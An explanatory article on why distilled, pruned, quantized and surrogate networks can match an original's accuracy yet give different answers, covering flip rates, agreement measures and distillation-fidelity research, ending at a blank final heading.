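# Equal accuracy, different answers: how distilled, pruned, quantized and interpretable versions of a network disagree with the original

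## How two models can share an accuracy and disagree

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output using many numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. The largest networks have billions of weights, and running them takes memory, electricity and time, so engineers often use a smaller version or one that needs less of these. Researchers also sometimes replace a network with a simpler model that behaves like it, because the simpler one is easier to understand. In both cases the usual check is accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model gets right. An original and its replacement can both score 70% while getting different inputs right, because accuracy measures only how many answers are right.

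### How people replace a network

The survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists quantization, pruning and distillation as the most common ways to compress a model.

Quantization stores a network's weights in fewer bits, and sometimes also its activations, the intermediate values it computes on its way to an answer. A number that took up 16 or 32 bits is stored in 8, 4 or even 2. This means rounding the numbers, because 4 bits can represent only 16 different values. The network's architecture stays the same, but nearly every weight changes slightly.

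Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the output. Engineers can delete individual weights, or they can remove whole neurons or layers, which makes it easier to speed up the network on ordinary hardware.

Knowledge distillation trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of the original, the teacher. If the teacher gives "dog" 70% and "wolf" 25%, the student gets more information than the label "dog" would provide. The student is usually smaller than the teacher. Engineers also chain these methods, for instance by distilling and then quantizing, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the order matters, since each step can change what the network computes.

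Most users of these methods want a drop-in replacement. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as getting the compressed model to behave like the original, rather than to be more capable. This matters because developers typically test one version of a model and deploy another, and what they learned about errors or biases in the tested version applies to the deployed one only as far as the two behave the same way.

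Two models that score the same on one kind of test can also score differently on another. *UniComp* (2026), which compares all three methods on language models, reports that a pruned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B kept about 84% of the original's score on knowledge questions but only 40% on reasoning. Quantized models stayed closest to their originals, but even they scored lower on hard reasoning and multilingual tasks. A wider set of benchmarks would expose this damage. The disagreement discussed below can exist even on a benchmark where the two models score the same.

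### Net change and gross change

To see it, someone has to compare the two models question by question. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, sort the questions into a two-by-two table. Here it is with invented numbers for a test of 1,000 questions:

| | Original wrong | Original right |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model wrong | a = 260 | b = 40 |
| Changed model right | c = 40 | d = 660 |

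The original gets b + d = 700 questions right and the changed model gets c + d = 700. When one subtracts these totals, d drops out, and the difference in accuracy over N questions is

(b − c) / N = (40 − 40) / 1,000 = 0.

A correctness flip is a question on which one model is right and the other wrong. The share of those is

(b + c) / N = (40 + 40) / 1,000 = 8%.

Accuracy reflects only the net change in correct answers, so it stays the same whether 4 answers become wrong and 4 become right, or 300 do each. Flips measure the gross change by counting answers that switch in either direction.

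The invented numbers are not far from real ones. Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open language model, and a version of it quantized to an 8-bit number format on 25,282 benchmark questions. Both models were right on 9,633 questions and both were wrong on 13,448. The quantized model got 1,095 questions wrong that the original got right, and 1,106 right that the original got wrong. It therefore answered only 11 more questions correctly, a difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy, although 2,201 answers (8.7%) changed between right and wrong.

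McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, checks whether the gap between b and c is larger than fair coin tosses would plausibly produce. It ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and computes (b − c)² / (b + c) from the rest. Values above about 3.84 count as significant at the usual 5% level. If 50 answers got worse and 30 got better, the statistic is 5. If 40 got worse and 40 got better, it is 0, and it is still 0 if the counts are 300 and 300. The test can therefore detect a loss of accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much the answers changed.

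### What counts as a change

The table doesn't show disagreements within cell a, the 260 questions that both models got wrong. If the original picks wrong answer B and the changed model picks wrong answer C, no correctness flip occurs. A prediction flip is any change in the top answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. Suppose 30 of the 260 questions changed in this way. Then the example has 80 correctness flips and 110 prediction flips, and agreement, the share of inputs on which the two models give the same top answer, is 89%. Counting only the correctness flips, which make up 8% of the questions, would overstate agreement as 92%.

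Papers differ on which of these they report, but often use the same word. Dutta and colleagues use "flips" for correctness flips alone. They argue that users may care less about a change from one wrong answer to another, and that in open-ended tasks two models rarely produce identical text, so counting every mismatch would inflate the figure. They estimate that on multiple-choice tests, including the omitted changes would raise their flip counts by roughly another 20 to 40%. When a task has only two possible answers, the two counts are equal, because every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some authors count flips per token (the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step), and that rate is not comparable to a rate per question.

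### How much agreement two accuracies allow

The accuracies of two models, P and Q, limit how often they can agree. The models give the same answer wherever both are right, so they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Those inputs make up at most (1 − P) + (1 − Q) of the total, reached when the models make no errors on the same inputs. Agreement is therefore at least P + Q − 1. It is also at most 1 − |P − Q|, because the better model must be right and the weaker one wrong on at least |P − Q| of the inputs.

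Two models with 80% accuracy can agree on anywhere from 60% of examples, if their errors never coincide, to 100%, if they make the same mistakes. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove the lower limit and conclude that one cannot infer disagreement from test accuracy.

The floor rises as the models improve, and so does the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance. If their errors fall independently, they are both right on a share PQ of inputs and both wrong on (1 − P)(1 − Q), and Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, take the sum as the overlap to expect from chance:

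| Accuracy of both models | Lowest possible agreement | Chance overlap | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 52% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 100% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 100% |

The chance column counts two wrong answers as a match even when they differ, so it slightly overstates how often two models would give the same answer by chance. Two models at 95% accuracy would agree on about 91% of inputs if their errors were independent, whereas the same agreement would be remarkable between two models at 60%. This is why *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) describes raw overlap as mostly a restatement of accuracy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) consider three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The middle model must agree with the best on at least 70% of inputs and the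 weakest can agree with it on at most 60%, though neither has learned anything from it.

A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which rescales the observed overlap so that chance scores 0 and perfect overlap scores 1:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Correcting for chance agreement can separate results that look similar. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built decision trees, which classify by a series of readable yes-or-no tests, to stand in for neural networks. They measured fidelity, the share of test examples that the tree and network classified the same way. (Fidelity now means, more broadly, how closely a model reproduces the original's outputs, right or wrong, and agreement is its simplest measure.) On US congressional voting records, the network's accuracy was 92.2%, the tree's was 90.8%, and fidelity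 was 95.9%. On recognising promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the network scored 90.6%, the tree 87.6%, and fidelity was 85.7%. Chance alone would produce agreement of about 84% on the first task and 81% on the second. Kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.74 for the voting tree and 0.27 for the promoter tree. The promoter tree is only three points less accurate than its network, but it would be a poor guide to the network's reasons.

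In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain that when two models have equal accuracy, kappa equals the share of results that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest left to chance at the same accuracy. In the invented example above, the observed overlap is 92% and the expected overlap is 58%, so kappa is 0.81. They also show that the correction is incomplete. For example, if either model is perfect, kappa is zero or undefined regardless of the other's results.

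Separately trained networks tend to make errors on the same inputs, so chance is not always the right baseline for judging agreement between models. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained an image classifier several times from different random starting points, reaching about 92% accuracy each time. Pairs of these networks disagreed on about 8% of test images, whereas independent errors would have produced about 15%. A compressed model that agrees with its original on 92% of inputs may therefore be no closer to it than a separately trained network would be.

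Disagreement matters even to someone who cares only about accuracy, because it makes an improvement harder to confirm. In *Launch and Iterate*, a 2016 paper from Google, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues studied the share of predictions that change between one version of a model and the next, which they named churn. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. At 1%, every changed prediction is an improvement, and labelling ten of them is enough to establish that the new version is better. At 19%, only 10 in 19 changed predictions are improvements, and almost a thousand must be labelled.

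### Measures that use the probabilities

Agreement looks only at the top answer. Most networks also attach a probability to every possible answer, and these can shift a good deal before the top answer changes. For one input, let p(v) be the probability that the original model gives to answer v, and q(v) the probability that the changed model gives to it. With N inputs, the measures are:

- Agreement = (number of inputs on which p and q have the same most probable answer) / N.
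- Prediction flip rate = 1 − agreement.
- Correctness flip rate = (b + c) / N.
- Margin = p(best answer) − p(second-best answer). Some models produce scores that are not probabilities, and then the margin is the gap in score.
- KL divergence: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], with the sum running over all answers v.
- Total variation: TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|.

Papers usually average KL divergence and total variation over inputs or tokens. KL divergence is zero when the distributions match and grows without limit as q approaches zero on an answer that is likely under p. It is not symmetric, so swapping p and q can change its value. Total variation ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

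Compression can shift a model's probabilities by the same amount in two cases but change the top answer in only one. Suppose the original gives three answers 50%, 40% and 10%, and compression turns this into 42%, 48% and 10%. Total variation is 0.08, KL divergence is 0.014 (with natural logarithms), and the top answer flips. Now suppose the original gives 90%, 5% and 5%, which becomes 82%, 13% and 5%. Total variation is again 0.08 and KL divergence is more than twice as large, at 0.036, but the top answer stays the same. The outcomes differ because the original's margin, the gap between its top two probabilities, is 0.10 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that the top answer can change only if total variation is at least half the margin, since the probability lost by the old top answer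 and gained by the new one must together cover the gap. Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models, Felicio also found that the flip rate per token roughly equalled the average total variation. KL divergence predicted flips less reliably across different models and texts. In 11% of comparisons where flip rates differed by at least a tenth, the compressed model with the lower KL divergence had the higher flip rate.

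*Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared compressed versions of BERT, an earlier language model, with the original on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It reported label loyalty, another name for agreement, and probability loyalty, which compares the full distributions using a symmetric variant of KL divergence. Rounding BERT to 8 bits cut its accuracy from 84.5% to 80.7% on one part of the test, with label loyalty at 89.6%. Further training on the correct labels raised accuracy to 82.9% but left label loyalty almost unchanged at 89.7%. Training on the original's probabilities instead raised accuracy to 84.1% and label loyalty to 94.0%. The resulting model was only 0.4 points less accurate than the original but gave a different label on 6% of inputs.

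## A network distilled into a copy of itself

Xu and colleagues' compressed BERT had lost numerical precision, and a distilled student is usually smaller than its teacher. Either loss could explain some disagreement. Stanton and colleagues removed that explanation by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher, which is called self-distillation. The student could then match the teacher perfectly, because with the same weights it would produce the same outputs. On all but the easiest task, however, their students were still far from matching the teacher.

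Their 2021 paper separated fidelity from generalization, which is how accurately the student answers on new inputs. Most earlier papers on distillation reported only generalization, so readers could easily assume that an accurate student also matched its teacher closely.

### The distillation loss

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In distillation, one first divides the logits by a number τ, called the temperature. Let p_j be the probability that the teacher then gives to class j, and q_j the student's. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise

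L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_distill, with L_distill = −τ² Σ p_j log q_j.

L_label is the ordinary loss on the correct labels, and α sets its weight. L_distill is smallest when q equals p for every class. At τ = 1 it differs from KL(p‖q) only by a term that does not depend on the student. Stanton and colleagues set α to 0 in their main experiments, so the student was trained only to match the teacher. When they added the correct labels during self-distillation, the student's accuracy rose but its agreement with the teacher did not.

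Temperature controls how much the unlikely classes matter. Suppose the teacher's logits for three classes are 10, 6 and 2. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, which is hardly more informative than the label alone. At τ = 4 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the student also has to get the second and third classes roughly right. At very high temperatures, minimizing the loss is close to matching the teacher's raw logits, with equal weight on every class. The temperature matters because a large image classifier is almost certain of its answers on its own training images. At τ = 1, a student distilled from three such networks together did no better than a student distilled from one.

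### An easy copy and a hard one

The easy case used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and LeNet-5, a small early image network. Stanton and colleagues trained the teacher on only 200 images, and it reached 84 to 86% accuracy. Any teacher trained on the full set would have scored over 99%, leaving little room for disagreement. They distilled the teacher into another LeNet-5, using the 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test images. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15% of them, the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes.

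The hard case used CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and ResNet-56, a network with 56 layers. The training set also included synthetic images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces pictures resembling those it was trained on. Agreement on test images rose with the number of synthetic images but stayed below 80%.

The two cases differ in how much data the student saw, as well as in the difficulty of the task. The LeNet-5 student saw hundreds or thousands of times as many images as its teacher had trained on, while the ResNet-56 student saw about twice as many. The contrast alone doesn't show that bigger networks are harder to copy, because the ResNet-56 student may have had too few examples. Stanton and colleagues raised this possibility and then tested it.

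### Why a student that beats its teacher has failed to copy it

The ResNet-56 student trained without synthetic images was more accurate than its teacher. As synthetic images raised the student's agreement with the teacher, its accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

This is less strange than it sounds. A perfect copy would have exactly the teacher's accuracy, so the student can only do better by answering differently on some inputs that the teacher gets wrong. A student that beats its teacher by two points must disagree with it on at least 2% of inputs. What needs explaining is that the students disagreed far more often than their gains required. Stanton and colleagues also distilled image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and text classifiers on IMDB, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative:

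| Task | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

IMDB reviews have only two possible labels, so when the student and teacher disagree, exactly one of them is right. With a single teacher, 13.5% of the answers changed and accuracy rose by 1.0 point, so the student corrected the teacher on about 7.3% of the reviews and made new mistakes on about 6.3%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is about 0.58. On ImageNet, the student disagreed with its single teacher on 14.5% of images and was half a point more accurate.

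Copying the teacher more closely should help when the teacher is much better than the student. Distillation was invented for this situation, and the five-network rows in the table are examples of it. The teacher in these cases is an ensemble, meaning several separately trained networks whose probabilities are averaged. When Stanton and colleagues used an ensemble of three ResNet-56 networks as the teacher, agreement and accuracy rose together as they added synthetic images. But as they enlarged the ensemble up to twelve networks, agreement kept rising while the student's accuracy barely improved beyond about four networks. The student that agreed most with its ensemble was always the best calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence was closest to how often it was right, but it was not always the most accurate.

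Fidelity is also useful only to the extent that the teacher is accurate. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that as the teacher misses more of the true task, the student's error on that task grows while its error in imitating the teacher stays the same.

### A student of another teacher

The agreement figures above are hard to interpret without a baseline, because accurate networks agree on many inputs even if neither has learned from the other. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained a second teacher independently of the first and distilled a student from it in the same way. They then measured how often this second student agreed with the first teacher, whose outputs were not used in its training.

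If a student learns something specific to its teacher through distillation, it should agree with that teacher much more than the other teacher's student does. Often it agreed with its teacher on only slightly more test images than the other student did.

An agreement figure like 85% therefore doesn't show on its own that a student has mostly succeeded in copying its teacher. Suppose a teacher's own student agrees with it on 85% of images and the independent student agrees on 83% (invented numbers). Only the two-point difference is evidence of copying this teacher in particular. The other 83 points come from both students being good at the task and, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues found for separately trained networks, from a tendency to make errors on the same inputs.

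The control shows that agreement on the top answer is weak evidence that a student has learned how one particular network reaches its answers. That would matter to anyone who distils a network into a simpler model to understand it. Both students trained on a teacher's probabilities and may still have learned what any competent teacher would convey, for instance that a photograph of a wolf looks somewhat like a dog.

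### Capacity, architecture and dataset

Stanton and colleagues then examined possible causes of the disagreement. Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause in self-distillation, since the student is as large as the teacher. It could still matter when the teacher is an ensemble, because a single network may be too small to imitate several at once. However, doubling the student's depth raised test agreement by only two or three points.

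The disagreement also appeared with networks other than ResNets and datasets other than CIFAR-100. Distilling five VGG-16s (an older kind of image network) into one never produced agreement above 85%. Agreement stayed between about 85% and 91% on ImageNet, which is much larger than CIFAR-100, and on IMDB, which consists of text.

### Too little data, or the wrong data

Another possible explanation is that many different students match the teacher on the distillation images but disagree with it elsewhere. Training on those images then does not favor the faithful student over the others, which Stanton and colleagues call an identifiability problem. If this is the main cause, showing the student more varied images should help.

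They tested this with a teacher made of five ResNet-56 networks. The plain baseline was to flip images horizontally and crop them at random, as in the teacher's own training. To this they added, in separate runs:

- rotations, vertical flips and changes of colour;
- MixUp, which blends pairs of images;
- synthetic images from the GAN;
- random noise;
- photographs of house numbers, which have nothing to do with the CIFAR-100 classes.

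MixUp at a temperature of 4 gave the highest test agreement, 86%, compared with 84.5% for the plain baseline at the same temperature. Noise and house numbers did worse than the baseline on every measure. Raising the temperature, which adds no images, helped more than most of the extra data. MixUp and the synthetic images gave the most accurate students, but not at the settings that gave the best agreement.

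The student may have disagreed with the teacher because it was distilled on images the teacher had already fitted, where the teacher's outputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on new images. To test this, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in two and trained the teacher on one half. They distilled one student on that same half, one on the unseen half and one on both. As expected, the student that used the unseen half agreed with the teacher more than the student that reused the teacher's half, but it was less accurate. Using both halves worked best, but the highest agreement was again only about 85%.

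### Disagreement on the training images

All these figures are for test images. Stanton and colleagues next checked the images they had used to distil the student, where the loss directly penalised every mismatch.

The ResNet-56 student matched its teacher almost perfectly on the training images when they were augmented only with plain flips and crops. Training agreement fell to 95% when 50,000 synthetic images were added, and was between 80% and 90% with rotations, vertical flips or colour changes. It fell to about 60% in self-distillation with all three at once. The student could represent the teacher exactly, but training did not find weights that matched it on the data provided.

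To look more closely, they switched to ResNet-20, a smaller network where the problem appears even with plain flips and crops. They also replaced its batch normalization layers with layer normalization, which keeps no statistics from training. Batch normalization uses such statistics to rescale a network's activations, so two networks with identical weights can still make different predictions.

After the usual 300 epochs (passes through the training set), the ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of training images. After 5,000 epochs it agreed on 83.3%, but the last 4,000 epochs added only about two points. The long runs also left out weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so training time was not the only difference. Replacing the standard optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, with Adam lowered agreement.

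Stanton and colleagues then gave the student a head start. They mixed the trained teacher's weights with random ones:

starting weights = λ · (teacher's weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights).

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary distillation, and at λ = 1 the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher. For values up to 0.25, the final loss was well above the minimum and the student disagreed substantially with its teacher. At 0.375 the final loss dropped to the minimum and agreement jumped to nearly 100%, where it stayed for larger values.

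The loss is like a landscape in which each location is a possible set of weights and the height is the loss. Training moves the weights downhill. Stanton and colleagues plotted slices of this landscape and found that students starting far from the teacher had settled in a separate valley with a higher floor. The student starting at 0.375 ended in the teacher's valley.

A useful head start requires starting the student from the teacher's final weights, and anyone who has those can copy them if the architectures match. Stanton and colleagues also tried starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights. Test agreement with the teacher was 77.1%, against 77.2% for students with fresh random weights. The student's internal activations became slightly more similar to the teacher's, but its answers did not.

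### How much optimization explains

Stanton and colleagues conclude that optimization is a root cause of low fidelity, because a perfect solution exists and training fails to find it. The evidence for this is stronger for some networks than for others.

| Self-distillation on CIFAR-100 | Agreement on training images | Agreement on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, flips and crops | almost 100% | below 80% |
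| ResNet-56, with 50,000 synthetic images | 95% | below 80% |
| ResNet-20, 300 epochs | 79% | about 77% |

The evidence that the disagreement comes from poor optimization is strong for ResNet-20. The student disagreed with its teacher on 21% of the images it trained on and about 23% of new ones, so nearly all the disagreement was already there in training. The evidence is much weaker for ResNet-56, the paper's main example. The optimizer came close to solving the problem it was given, and the student still disagreed with the teacher on more than a fifth of new images. By the paper's definitions, that is mostly an identifiability problem.

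Stanton and colleagues answer that the two causes are linked. More varied images would constrain the student more, but they also make the teacher harder to match. Training agreement fell from almost 100% to 95% and then 60% as the images became more varied. This seems to explain why adding data helped so little. But the 60% figure is for rotated, flipped and recoloured images, on which the teacher's answers are presumably less settled than on ordinary photographs. Students distilled on those images had the lowest training agreement, yet they agreed with the teacher on test images more than some students with higher training agreement did. So a student can match the teacher poorly on its distillation images without being a worse copy on ordinary ones.

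The head-start experiment shows that training can reach a faithful solution from nearby, but not whether a better optimizer or much longer training could reach one from a random start.

### Patient and consistent teaching

In *Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues at Google (2021) treated distillation as matching two functions over as many inputs as possible. They showed the teacher and student exactly the same view of each image, varied those views heavily, and trained for a very long time. After 9,600 epochs on ImageNet, their student reached 82.31% accuracy, against 83.0% for its teacher. When they instead kept the teacher's outputs fixed while the student's views changed, the training loss was lower but the student performed worse.

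Beyer and colleagues' student processed roughly 12 billion views of ImageNet's 1.28 million or so training images, about 50 times as many views as in Stanton and colleagues' 5,000 epochs on CIFAR-100. Beyer and colleagues reported accuracy but not agreement, so their result doesn't show whether longer training fixes low fidelity. Accuracies of 82.31% and 83.0% are compatible with any agreement from about 65% to 99%. Their student may have been a very close copy, or it may have disagreed with its teacher on one image in seven, like the ImageNet student in the table above. Stanton and colleagues had tried several of the same techniques, including identical views for both networks, MixUp and longer training, and found that they raised accuracy but left a large disagreement.

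Beyer and colleagues also used a more elaborate optimizer, Shampoo, which reached good results faster. Stanton and colleagues point out that its results otherwise resembled Adam's, so these results give little reason to think that changing the optimizer would fix fidelity. The advice to be patient may not apply to language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that distilling on a large amount of text, with the best teacher, gave the same result as ordinary training on the same amount.

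### A pattern in the disagreement

Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found that students depart from their teachers in a systematic way. In more than 20 image and text settings, they compared how confident the two networks were in the teacher's top answer on each input. On images where the teacher was unsure, the student was usually even less sure. On text where the teacher was already confident, the student was often even more confident. The pattern was missing in some settings, especially for text when the student and teacher had different architectures, although the two networks still deviated from each other there.

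Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 student on CIFAR-100 that reached 74.6% test accuracy, against 72.5% for a teacher with the same architecture, even though the student was less accurate on the training images (97.0% against almost 100%). The student corrected some of the teacher's test errors and made new ones. The test images on which it had lost confidence were roughly those that at least one of the two networks got wrong. The researchers suspect that many of these images are inherently ambiguous, resembling more than one class.

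The proposed explanation is that gradient descent learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. In linear regression, the simplest case, a teacher trained for time T has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of a pattern with strength λ. A student trained for the same time on the teacher's outputs learns that same fraction of what the teacher learned, so its share of the original pattern is the square of the teacher's. If the teacher has learned 95% of a strong pattern and 26% of a weak one, the student learns 90% of the strong pattern and 7% of the weak one.

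This can make the student better, because the weak patterns include much of the noise. Nagarajan and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images and distilled a ResNet-56 into a copy of itself. The student scored 72.7%, compared with 69.8% for the teacher, and had even lower confidence than the teacher on the mislabelled images. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) instead propose that students surpass their teachers because self-distillation leads to flatter valleys in the loss landscape, where solutions tend to generalize better.

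According to Nagarajan and colleagues, some of the infidelity in the earlier result is a regular side effect of the training method and can be useful. Their account doesn't replace the optimization explanation. In the linear case the effect should fade with enough training, but in real networks it persisted after about twice the usual training time. They leave open whether ten times the usual training would remove it or whether the student has reached a local optimum, where no small change to its weights reduces the training loss.

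*Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) offers some independent evidence for such valleys. It reports a similar head-start experiment with untrained teachers. Students behaved much the same until about 60% of the mix was fresh random weights. Beyond that, they learned more slowly and their internal features were less useful for classifying images. Stanton and colleagues' students began to fail at a similar point, 62.5% random or a little more, but the two experiments measured different things, so the match may be a coincidence. Sarnthein and colleagues suggest that students starting far from the teacher get caught in poor local minima. Safran and Shamir proved in 2017 that such minima exist when certain two-layer networks learn from a teacher, though those networks are far simpler than a ResNet.

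Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) tested the two causes most directly in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They gave students up to 20 times as many images as the teacher had trained on, and agreement on training and test images converged to the same value, which was still below 100%. Enough data therefore seems to remove the identifiability problem but leave some disagreement that more data does not fix. The remaining disagreement fits the optimization explanation, although Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they had not tuned their training settings, which could itself have kept agreement down.

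## What students copy from their teachers

Stanton and colleagues found that a student often agreed with its teacher only slightly more than a student trained by a different teacher did. That result doesn't show whether the extra agreement was on the teacher's right answers or its wrong ones. Copying right answers makes a student more accurate, but copying wrong ones gives it flaws that its accuracy may not reveal.

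In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained 4,189 networks on images, sound and text. They found that when students copied their teachers substantially, agreement increased more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its correct ones.

### Isolating the teacher's influence

In the main experiments, each student had its teacher's architecture and started from the same random weights. For most combinations of network and dataset, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained three teachers, and ten students per teacher in every condition. They trained each student on a mix of the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities, with a weight w of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 on the teacher. The temperature was 1 except in experiments on the effect of temperature.

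They compared these students with two controls. The first was a network trained only on the labels, from the same starting weights but with the data in a different order, to measure how much two networks agree simply because they learned the same task. The second, random control distillation, used the same loss but replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. This is equivalent to label smoothing, a standard method that, like distillation, discourages a classifier from being too certain, but it gives the student no information about the teacher.

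Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how often the student's top answer differed from the teacher's, how often the two ranked the classes differently, and how far apart their probabilities were on two distance measures. They counted knowledge as transferred only if, on most of these measures, the students were significantly closer to the teacher than both controls were.

They then measured agreement separately on the test inputs that the teacher gets right and those it gets wrong. For each group, they subtracted the best control's agreement rate from the student's. If this difference is larger on the inputs the teacher gets wrong, they call the transfer negative and asymmetric.

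### More agreement on the wrong answers

The image experiment used ResNet-50 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. At first, distillation raised agreement with the teacher only from 84.7% to 84.9%. The teacher had learned to classify 99.98% of its training images correctly, so its probabilities on them were nearly identical to the labels.

Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained new teachers on randomly distorted images. The first teacher's training accuracy fell to 84.0%, while its test accuracy rose from 60.5% to 63.9%. Its students copied far more than before. The language experiment used Nano-GPT, a small model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's text. The teacher was right 57.3% of the time.

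| Task | How the student was trained | Accuracy | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, distorted images | Labels only | 64.0% | 80.4% |
| | Distillation, w = 0.9 | 64.2% | 86.4% |
| | Equal probabilities, w = 0.5 | 65.7% | 76.0% |
| Nano-GPT | Labels only | 57.4% | 75.4% |
| | Distillation, w = 0.9 | 58.1% | 81.8% |
| | Equal probabilities, w = 0.5 | 57.8% | 75.7% |

On TinyImageNet, agreement between student and teacher rose by about 12 points where the teacher was wrong. Overall agreement rose by only 6 points, so the gain where the teacher was right can have been only 2 or 3 points. For Nano-GPT, agreement rose by about 10 points where the teacher was wrong and just over 2 where it was right.

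These gains are measured on groups of different sizes, because the teacher is right more often than it is wrong. The teacher gets 36% of images wrong, so a gain of twelve points on those images is about 4.3% of all images. The gain on right answers is about 1.7% of all images. So the gain in copied errors is also larger in absolute numbers, though by a smaller ratio than the two rates suggest.

Yet the distilled students were no less accurate than the label-trained ones. By the same rough arithmetic, about a third of the copied errors replaced answers that the student would otherwise have got right, and correct answers newly copied from the teacher offset these losses. The other two thirds replaced different wrong answers, so they did not affect accuracy.

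### Why errors transfer more

Mason-Williams and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the loss. Let p_k and q_k be the teacher's and student's probabilities for class k, and let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. At temperature 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's logit for class k is

q_k − [(1 − w) · y_k + w · p_k].

Training therefore pulls the student's probabilities towards a mixture of the label and the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the correct answer is A, but the teacher gives A 30%, B 60% and C 10%. With w = 0.5, the student's targets are 65% for A and 30% for B, so it learns to answer A. With w = 0.9, the targets are 37% and 54%, so it learns to answer B.

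When the teacher is right and nearly certain, the mixture is almost the same as the label, which the control also receives. The teacher adds most where its output differs from the label, and some of those differences are errors. This fits the TinyImageNet result, where students copied little until the teacher fitted its training images less closely. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, students also copied most from the teacher with the highest training loss.

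Part of the asymmetry may arise because students had more room to increase their agreement with the teacher on its wrong answers than on its right ones. On TinyImageNet, the label-trained control and the teacher were almost equally accurate and disagreed on 19.6% of images. Images that only the teacher got right can make up at most half of those disagreements. The control therefore already matched at least 85% of the teacher's right answers, but at most 73% of its wrong ones. This left students at most 15 points to gain on right answers and at least 27 on wrong ones. They could have closed a similar share of both gaps and still shown a much larger gain on wrong answers.

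The pattern held in other settings where transfer was substantial, including sound recordings and students smaller than their teacher. When Mason-Williams and colleagues widened a small language student from 10% to 100% of the teacher's width, the gain on right answers grew about 2.4 times and the gain on wrong ones more than 5 times. Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 reduced the largest gain on wrong answers from 6.3 to 2.2 points, but it also reduced the gain on right ones from 1.85 to 0.11. This effect may not be general, because a higher temperature had improved agreement in Stanton and colleagues' image experiments.

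### A planted error

To check that a student can copy one particular mistake, Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced every "the" in a Nano-GPT teacher's training text with "tha". They then counted how often each model completed "th" in either way on unaltered text:

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Label-trained control | 106 | 665 |
| Student, w = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
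| Student, w = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, w = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

The student copied the error almost completely when the teacher's weight was high, and not at all when it was low. This is stronger evidence of copying than the agreement rates, because the researchers introduced the error themselves.

### Inherited and removed mistakes

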